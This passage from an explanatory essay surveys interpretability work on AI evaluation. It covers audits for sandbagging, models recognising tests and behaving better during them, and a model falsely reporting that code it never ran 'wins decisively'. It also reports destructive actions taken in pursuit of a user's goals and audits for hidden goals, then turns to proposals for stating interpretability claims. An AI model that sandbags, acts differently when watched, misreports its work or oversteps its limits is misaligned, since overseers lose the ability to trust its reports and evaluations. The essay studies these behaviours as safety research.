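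With no failures, the upper bounds on the share of transcripts that this grader would rate higher are about 1% for the 300 transcripts and 0.6% for the 500. If the grader noticed only half of all sandbagging, both bounds would double. Anthropic calls the audit "lightweight" and appropriately claims only that it "generally did not see any signs" of sandbagging that would have affected the results. The audit was also black-box, meaning it used the model's text and not its activations.

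### Whether a model recognises tests

Random trials are a poor guide to ordinary use if the model can recognize tests and behaves differently during them. Developers have most visibly used evidence from model internals to address this problem.

In 2025, Anthropic's usual tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic researchers made a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations to weaken the model's representation of being in a test. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

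One intervention therefore undermined a reassuring result, even though the researchers understood very little of the model. However, the 8% does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Subtracting the vector only partly removed the model's awareness of tests, so the rate could have been higher if that awareness had been removed completely. The subtraction could also have had side effects that caused some of the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this kind of work.

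Anthropic's system cards for later models contain more claims about what the model represents. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic also reported that the model sometimes thought about tests or grading without mentioning this in its text.

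### Activations decoded into words

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns the activation at one token into a text description. The investigator looked for places where the description differed from what the model had written or went beyond it. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

In one coding session, the model could not run code. It rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, produced two versions, and reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs. The transcript alone proves that claim false. The NLA's descriptions at the tokens where the model made it included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", which suggests that the model was not simply confused.

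In another case, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become very dependent on it. It declined to make major decisions for the user and kept suggesting other people the user could turn to, including a therapist. Nobody in the conversation mentioned a test, but the NLA described it as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Because the model treated the conversation as a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it would behave with real users.

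These descriptions, like a successful probe, don't establish that the information caused the behaviour, and the describing model may have added unsupported details. Researchers could test for a causal role in the coding session by altering the activations that represent the missing simulation and checking whether the model still claimed to have run it.

Anthropic found the same kinds of behaviour as in earlier models and took none of them as a sign of significant misalignment, but it based that conclusion on narrow evidence. The investigator read only transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the findings can't show how common the behaviours are or what the monitoring missed. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, and later training may have changed them. Anthropic also warns that a sufficiently clever model trying to hide its intentions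 or capabilities might fool the company's assessments.

By November 2026, Anthropic was publishing rates of evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 for the model's awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected this awareness to a concrete choice.

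| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

A reader can't tell from the 43% how far to discount the audit. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The model might be slightly more careful in tests, or it might behave much worse outside them. Suppressing the awareness and repeating the audit, as researchers did with Sonnet 4.5, would help distinguish these possibilities.

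Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the 5.2 models said they suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

Another concern is that Claude is used to investigate Claude. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside review of an earlier card, points out that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. It concludes that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but does not claim that the model is unsafe. Anthropic has measured one possible bias of this kind. Mythos 5.1 scored bad transcripts about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had written them. This difference is small, but it measures only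 favouritism, so the comparison would not reveal a blind spot that all Claude models share.

### How Anthropic words claims of absence

A system card covers one model, whereas Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, sets out an overall argument about risk. It doesn't claim that its models are free of hidden misalignment. It calls "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" very unlikely, and supports this with four narrower claims:

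- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- It is somewhat unlikely that the particular training of these models produced it.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Four moderately strong reasons can together make a very strong case, but only if they wouldn't all fail from the same cause. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, the alignment assessment would be less reliable, and experience with earlier models might be too, where it came from similar tests.

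The report is more cautious about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, arguing that the expected harm is low and that people could probably limit it. This caution makes sense because a modest sample of a model's behaviour should reveal misalignment that affects most of it, but may miss misalignment confined to rare situations. The report also lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

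Anthropic's overall risk rating has also risen. In July 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk of Fable 5 as very low. By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. It kept that rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 later that month. Models' behaviour prompted the change, and internal evidence was only one input to the judgement.

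### Nanda's case for a portfolio

Nanda's essay disputes an argument he used to accept. The argument is that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI can output whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. He cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as having argued for that route.

Nanda agrees that behaviour alone is unreliable evidence, but he thinks people often fail to hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools leave errors, and superposition makes activations hard to read. He suggests that "highly reliable" could mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and doubts that either behavioural or interpretability methods will reach that level for AI systems far more intelligent than people. He isn't very confident in this forecast, and makes an exception for breakthroughs,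 including any made by AI systems.

A reader asked about a probe for strategic deception that the reader said was 95–99% accurate. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs and new generations of models. He thought that level of confidence might be possible for a well-studied model in a well-studied domain.

Nanda still considers interpretability worth investing in as one layer of defence among several. Its errors may differ from those of other methods, and a second clean audit is useful only if they do. Interpretability can also improve behavioural tests, as with Sonnet 4.5. He would consider it a success if it made people more likely to catch misalignment, even without near-certainty. For the first very powerful systems, he would probably prioritise simpler methods, such as reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

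### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. The team was disappointed with progress, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, backup components made the results of interventions harder to interpret, and most techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools.

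The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which have checkable results and stand in for research aims that can't yet be tested directly. Examples include finding a goal planted in a model, or predicting which prompt change will stop an unwanted behaviour. Researchers should try the simplest methods first and use complicated ones only if those fail.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders explains much of this. The team worked on them for much of 2024 and reduced their reconstruction error, but could not say what the lower error made possible. It learned more from specific tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were, however, useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

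A proxy task can mislead too. Google DeepMind describes a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss real strategic deception. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh thinks the approach commits to neither understanding the machine nor improving the metric, and that researchers should choose one.

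The team doesn't think others should abandon complete reverse engineering, which it calls "one bet among several". But it wants to judge that work as it judges its own, by whether it helps with useful tasks.

### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the more ambitious goal in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares behavioural experiments to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the conclusions drawn from them may be wrong. A debugger lets a programmer look inside the running program and can expose several false assumptions at once. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when nobody can tell from outside whether a model is scheming.

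He also argues that understanding lasts longer. Future systems will probably be very different from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to see when it will stop working.

Gao wants progress on stricter tests. In one, researchers replace a model's activations with the values their explanations predict, and the model should perform as well as before. In another, a circuit should pass causal scrubbing without losing performance. He admits that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest existing tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

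Gao's evidence of progress comes from models his team trained to have few connections. In these models, about half a dozen neurons and attention channels explain behaviours roughly as complex as the IOI task, whereas every head in the IOI circuit has 64 channels. The team also used a harder ablation test, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over all kinds of training text instead of over similar sentences. But a model built to be simple is easier to explain, and Gao only guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. His next milestone would be a fully interpretable counterpart of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model.

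The main objection in the comments is that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter considers this unattainable and wonders whether a less certain answer would still count as "ambitious". Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but thinks the possible benefit justifies the attempt.

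Google DeepMind would consider the Sonnet 4.5 result a success because a simple intervention repaired a broken test. By Gao's standard, the work would be incomplete, because nobody knows exactly why the vector works or when it will fail on a later model. Gao would consider an interpretable GPT-1 a major advance, while Google DeepMind would ask which safety task it made easier.

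## How to state an interpretability claim and its limits

Most people learn about an interpretability result from one sentence in an abstract, a system card or a news report. That sentence often overstates what the experiment showed. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 propose ways to prevent this.

### How papers word their claims now

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers in full. All ten claimed or implied that some part of a model causes its behaviour. Such a claim depends on assumptions, for instance that an ablation removes only what the researchers meant to remove. None of the papers had a section stating its assumptions, although six discussed some of them.

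The sample was small, Lin and Liu picked it deliberately rather than at random, and one person coded it. In a second audit, two people each coded 30 papers from titles, abstracts and publication details. They also recorded no dedicated section, but this adds little evidence because they couldn't tell from an abstract which sections a paper has.

The two coders also disagreed a lot. When they judged how far each paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same code to 57% of the papers, and chance alone would have produced about 42%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

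$$\kappa = \frac{0.57 - 0.42}{1 - 0.42} \approx 0.26$$

Perfect agreement would give 1. Lin and Liu also counted the papers that used a test score to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions behind it. They got 19 or 26 out of 30, depending on how they settled disagreements. They acknowledge that the audit doesn't estimate how common the problem is across the field.

Joshi and colleagues ran a larger pilot study, comparing the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method can show. The share fell to 47% when they excused common phrasings such as "the circuit". Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers.

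A language model did most of this coding, with some human checks. When seven models repeated it from fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%, so "about half" is a rough estimate. The coding also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues warn that the study measures the risk of misreading and doesn't show that the findings themselves are unreliable.

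A sentence can also match its experiment and still mislead, if another reasonable analysis would have given a different answer. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares thousands of defensible analyses of one model's behaviour on one task, with the resulting claims sorted into nine classes. The most common claim, from 41% of the analyses, placed the behaviour in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, placed it in the late layers. If $p_i$ is the share of analyses that lead to claim $i$, the chance that two random analyses disagree is

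$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2 \approx 0.73$$

A paper that ran only one of these analyses would give its readers no hint of this.

### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu distinguish between validating an explanation and identifying it. An explanation is validated when it passes a test, such as an ablation that changes the output as predicted. It is identified when the evidence and the stated assumptions rule out every other explanation. All 85 circuits in the XOR network gave the right outputs, so that test validated each of them but did not identify any one as the explanation.

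To get from a test result to a claim about the mechanism, researchers need an assumption that the test itself doesn't check:

| Result | Claim | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a component changes the output | The model normally uses this pathway | The patch did not activate a dormant pathway |
| Strengthening a feature changes the behaviour | The feature is one of the model's basic units | No other dictionary divides the activations equally well |
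| An algorithm and the network agree under intervention | The network runs this algorithm | The map between them did not supply the algorithm |
| Ablating a neuron changes nothing | The model does not use the concept | The concept is not spread over other neurons |

Lin and Liu borrow their remedy from econometrics, the branch of economics that estimates causal effects from data. Suppose economists claim that a training course raises wages, and their evidence is that people who won a place by lottery later earned more than people who lost. They would normally state that the claim assumes the lottery was fair, so a critic could check how the organisers ran it. Economists still argue about such assumptions, but they know which ones are in dispute.

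For interpretability papers, Lin and Liu propose five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change without it, or say what finding would count against it.
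5. Discuss what would be left of the conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

A paper could meet all five and still be wrong, because listing an assumption doesn't make it true. But listing assumptions lets readers see which one to check.

### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues start by classifying evidence on a three-rung ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first rung, association, concerns what occurs together. The second, intervention, concerns what happens when someone changes something. The third, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

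| Rung | Example of evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts sentiment from the activations of layer 12 | "Sentiment is decodable from layer 12" | "Layer 12 computes sentiment" |
| Intervention | Patching one attention head changes which name the model favours | "Changing this head affects the choice of name on these prompts" | "This head is the mechanism for choosing names" |
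| Counterfactual | A justified account of how one prompt would have turned out with a different activation | "On this prompt, the model would have answered 'Rome'" | "This layer encodes location" |

Joshi and colleagues place some terms inconsistently on their ladder. They put "encodes" on the top rung in the instructions for their pilot study, but treat "X encodes Y" as an association in their checklist for authors. They also classify interchange interventions as interventions in one place and as counterfactual evidence in another. Since even the ladder's proposers vary in how they use these terms, authors are better off describing what they did, as in "we replaced this activation and the answer changed".

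Joshi and colleagues also seem too strict about counterfactual claims, the top rung of the causal ladder. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have answered if one layer had held its activation from "The Colosseum is in". Researchers can find out by rerunning the prompt with that one activation changed, because a network with fixed weights computes the same scores each time it receives the same input, apart from small numerical differences. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching can't settle the question because we also need a causal model that specifies what else stays fixed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the network itself as the causal model.

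Caution is justified for counterfactual claims about concepts. To find out what a model would have answered if it had not represented Paris, for example, researchers have to know which activations represent Paris and nothing else.

### Four failure modes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds a way to sort the errors themselves. It distinguishes four:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
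|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Another sample or random seed would give a different result | A circuit search returns different connections for a new set of prompts |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | A single direction stands for the days of the week, which the model arranges in a circle |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | An XOR network has 85 working circuits |
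| Mismatch | The researchers measured one thing and claimed another | A probe's accuracy supports the claim that the model uses the information |

More data reduces estimation error but doesn't help with the other three. The paper presents non-identifiability as the deepest problem and illustrates it with a network much like the "either" network. If both inputs always have the same value $x$, which is 1 with probability 1/2, then A and B carry the same information, and each is enough to produce the right output.

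To compare explanations, the paper measures how badly each one answers a set of questions about the network. For $n$ questions that count equally, the average error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} D(q_j, \hat{q}_j)$$

where $q_j$ is the network's actual answer to question $j$, $\hat{q}_j$ is the answer that $e$ predicts, and $D$ is the size of the error. Here, $D$ is the share of inputs on which the prediction is wrong. With three questions, the errors are:

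| Explanation | Output without interference | Output with A set to 1 | Output with B set to 1 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0% | 0% | 50% | 17% |
| B alone | 0% | 50% | 0% | 17% |
| A and B together | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If researchers observe only the output and don't intervene on the network, all three explanations (A alone, B alone, and both together) fit perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally small. At this stage, researchers can accurately report that either pathway suffices and that the data fit all three explanations. Setting A and B to 1 separately leaves only the explanation that includes both. In a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish between the competing explanations.

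The paper recommends the following steps for reporting a result:

1. Specify the behaviour, the inputs, the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error.
2. Report how much error remains in the chosen explanation.
3. Work out whether the evidence supports one explanation or several, and report all of them if there are several.
4. Show how the result varies with the seed, the data and the choices made in the analysis.
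5. Compare the result with null controls.
6. State the scope, the assumptions and the alternatives that remain.

### Where the proposals differ

Suppose a probe predicts sentiment with 80% accuracy. Lin and Liu would ask whether the researchers are making a causal claim and, if so, on what assumptions. Joshi and colleagues would accept the claim that sentiment is decodable from the model, but not that the model computes it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would also require the probe's accuracy on networks with random weights. If that were 79%, sentiment would still be decodable from the trained model, but we would learn almost nothing about training from that fact.

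The three proposals complement one another. Under all of them, authors state what kind of claim they are making and keep it separate from the score that supports it. Only the dead salmon paper requires a null control for each finding, and only Joshi and colleagues match particular verbs to particular evidence. Lin and Liu require the least experimental evidence, since they let authors keep an untested assumption if they say what would count against it.

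### Objections

Some researchers regard interpretability as engineering and care only whether a method works. Lin and Liu reply that their requirements apply only to papers that use causal language. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practice task is informative about the real task only if it rules out mechanisms that would solve the practice task but fail on the real one.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for shared guidelines and proposes a minimum set of practices. It acknowledges that some work is hard to assess precisely, and recommends that researchers who cannot follow the practices estimate how uncertain their claims are. Others may find it premature to set standards for such a young field.

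Null controls vary in how much computation they need. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that some take a single run of the model, and that researchers can reuse stored activations to estimate uncertainty. With twenty null controls, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual 5% threshold. But researchers have to repeat their whole method on every control, and training twenty extra dictionaries with millions of features takes far more computation than training twenty extra probes.

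Strict rules could also discourage exploration. A researcher who reads through features looking for something odd has no hypothesis to test yet, and requiring null controls at that stage would mostly slow the work down. The dead salmon paper exempts exploratory work, and Joshi and colleagues say their checklist isn't meant to discourage it. The exemption is safe only if researchers label such results as hypotheses. If someone picks the most striking of 1,000 features, they need to test their explanation of what it does on examples other than the ones that made it striking.

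### A form for stating a claim

Together, the proposals suggest seven points that a full statement should cover:

1. Behaviour and inputs: what the model does, and on which inputs the researchers tested it.
2. Kind of claim: an association, the effect of an intervention or a counterfactual, and whether the claim also excludes other explanations.
3. Evidence: the result, its size, and how much it varies.
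4. Remainder: the part of the behaviour or activations that the explanation does not account for.
5. Rivals and null controls: the alternatives the researchers tested, those they didn't, and what the same analysis found where the mechanism was absent.
6. Assumptions: what has to be true for the evidence to support the claim.
7. Refutation: a result that would make the researchers withdraw the claim.

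*Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that scientific models come with a short "mechanism card" listing the assumptions behind an explanation. If the data fit more than one mechanism, authors should say which mechanisms the evidence rules out and which remain possible. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* suggests a shared, machine-readable format so that other laboratories can recompute the scores.

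#### "We found the circuit for this task"

The word "the" excludes other circuits, and "this task" covers every way of phrasing it. For the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, the evidence supports neither. Filling in the form makes this visible:

| Point | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and inputs | Favouring the right name over the repeated one, on sentences built from 15 templates |
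| Kind of claim | The effect of an intervention, with no claim that the circuit is unique |
| Evidence | 26 attention heads keep 87% of the model's average preference when averages replace the other heads' outputs |
| Remainder | 13% of the preference, and the workings of the MLPs |
| Rivals and null controls | The circuit beat random circuits with 90% of the model's connections; nobody has ruled out other circuits that do as well |
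| Assumptions | The averages remove only information about the particular names, and the ablation doesn't make other heads change their roles |
| Refutation | On new sentences from the same templates, the circuit's average preference falls below 80% of the model's |

The 80% threshold is an example. Researchers would have to choose one before running the new test, and explain why a lower score would be too low for their purpose. The form leads to a sentence such as:

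> In GPT-2 small, a circuit of 26 attention heads accounts for most of the model's preference for the right name on sentences built from 15 templates. Other circuits may also account for most of it, and this one does not match the model's behavior on sentences that repeat both names.

If different analyses lead to different claims, the statement should give the share of analyses that support the reported claim. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, fewer than half the analyses supported the most common claim, so stating only "we found the circuit in the early layers" would hide most of the results.

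#### "This feature represents deception"

Joshi and colleagues list a nearly identical sentence as an example of top-rung wording. Researchers often base this claim on associations. In a hypothetical example, a feature is active on 90% of passages in which someone lies and on 8% of passages in which nobody does.

Whether "deception" is the right label depends on what the researchers compared. If the passages about lying came from novels and the others from news reports, the feature might respond to fiction. To test this, the researchers could check honest passages from novels. If the feature is active on 55% of those, most of the original difference came from the source of the text, not lying. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about a feature for honesty, which might equally be a feature for formality if honest examples tend to be formal.

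Suppose the researchers also strengthen the feature and the share of false answers rises from 5% to 30%. When they strengthen random features by the same amount, the share rises to 12%. Eftekharizadeh proposes reading such a result as the excess over the control:

$$(30 - 5) - (12 - 5) = 18 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the researchers searched many features to find this one, a fairer control would be the feature the same search finds when the labels are scrambled.

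> Among our passages from novels, this feature is active on 90% of those in which a character lies and 55% of those in which no character lies. Strengthening it raises the share of false answers by 18 percentage points more than strengthening random features does. We have not tested whether the model uses the feature when it deceives someone without our intervention.

For safety, the most important limit to state is that a model's feature for reading about lies may play no part in telling them. The description of the feature would be wrong if the feature were just as active on new honest passages from novels. A claim that the model uses the feature to deceive would need further evidence. For instance, researchers could ablate the feature in situations where the model tends to deceive. If the model kept deceiving at the same rate, that would count against the claim without refuting it, since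 another component might have taken over.

#### "The model has no hidden goal"

This sentence covers every component and every input, which no audit of a language model can do. Researchers can report what they looked for and how good they are at finding it. With invented figures again, the statement might be:

> Our audit found no hidden goal in this model. When we gave hidden goals to 20 other models, the same audit found 14 of the goals. It also falsely reported a hidden goal in 2 of 20 models that had none. We do not know how well it detects goals that arise in ordinary training.

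Writing "14 of 20 models" instead of "70%" lets readers judge how precise the figure is. If the 20 models are like a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 46% to 88%.

If someone later discovers a hidden goal, "the model has no hidden goal" is false, but "our audit found no hidden goal" remains true. A report that nothing could contradict would be of little use, so it also needs the audit's detection rate, which readers can use to predict how many of the next set of planted goals the audit will find. If the auditors train 20 more models by a different method and find only 5 of the planted goals, readers have good reason to trust the audit's negative result less.

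### Short versions for lay readers

A news report or a summary for executives has no room for seven points. It can leave out the method and most of the figures, but it should keep the scope and the doubt most likely to change what a reader does with the result.

| Overstated | Short version |
|---|---|
| We found the circuit for this task | Researchers found parts of a small, old language model that do most of the work of choosing a name in one kind of sentence. Other parts may be able to do it too. |
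| This feature represents deception | Researchers found a pattern that is more common when a model reads about lying and that leads to more false answers when they strengthen it. They don't know whether the model uses it to deceive anyone. |
| The model has no hidden goal | Testers looked for a hidden goal and found none. Their tests missed 6 of the 20 goals they had planted in other models, and might miss more of the goals that arise naturally. |

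Each short version takes two or three sentences. That is enough room to state a specific limit, such as that the audit missed nearly a third of the planted goals, which an executive would not learn from "more research is needed."

### Caveats that fit any result

Authors can also err by adding warnings so general that they would be true of any paper, such as "Our findings may not generalise" or "no explanation of a neural network is infallible". These don't show readers where this particular explanation is likely to fail. Lin and Liu propose a compulsory section on assumptions but foresee that it could fill up with standard phrases, so they want reviewers to check whether the assumptions and tests have substance.

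A useful caveat describes a specific case. For example, "when both names occur twice, the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does" is more informative than "the circuit may not generalise". Researchers who haven't tested any other cases can say which one worries them most and why.

Weak verbs can also make a claim uninformative. "This neuron is associated with deception" claims only a correlation, which is true of a great many neurons, since a correlation of 0.002 is statistically significant in a sample of a million independent tokens. "This head plays a role in the task" has the same problem, because ablating almost any head changes the output slightly. Both claims become informative when they include the size of the effect and compare it with the effect of other neurons or heads.

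*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis. If researchers announce that a circuit must keep 80% of the model's performance to "explain the behaviour" and it keeps 60%, they can still report that it "contributes to the behaviour", but readers will know that the stronger claim failed. *Explanation Multiplicity* set a threshold of 20% disagreement between analyses for its main measure in advance, so how to interpret its result of 73% was already settled.

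A threshold is useful only if a false claim would probably fail to meet it. If random circuits also keep 80% of the model's performance, a proposed circuit that keeps 80% doesn't support the claim. Researchers can choose a better threshold by running the null controls first and setting it well above their scores.
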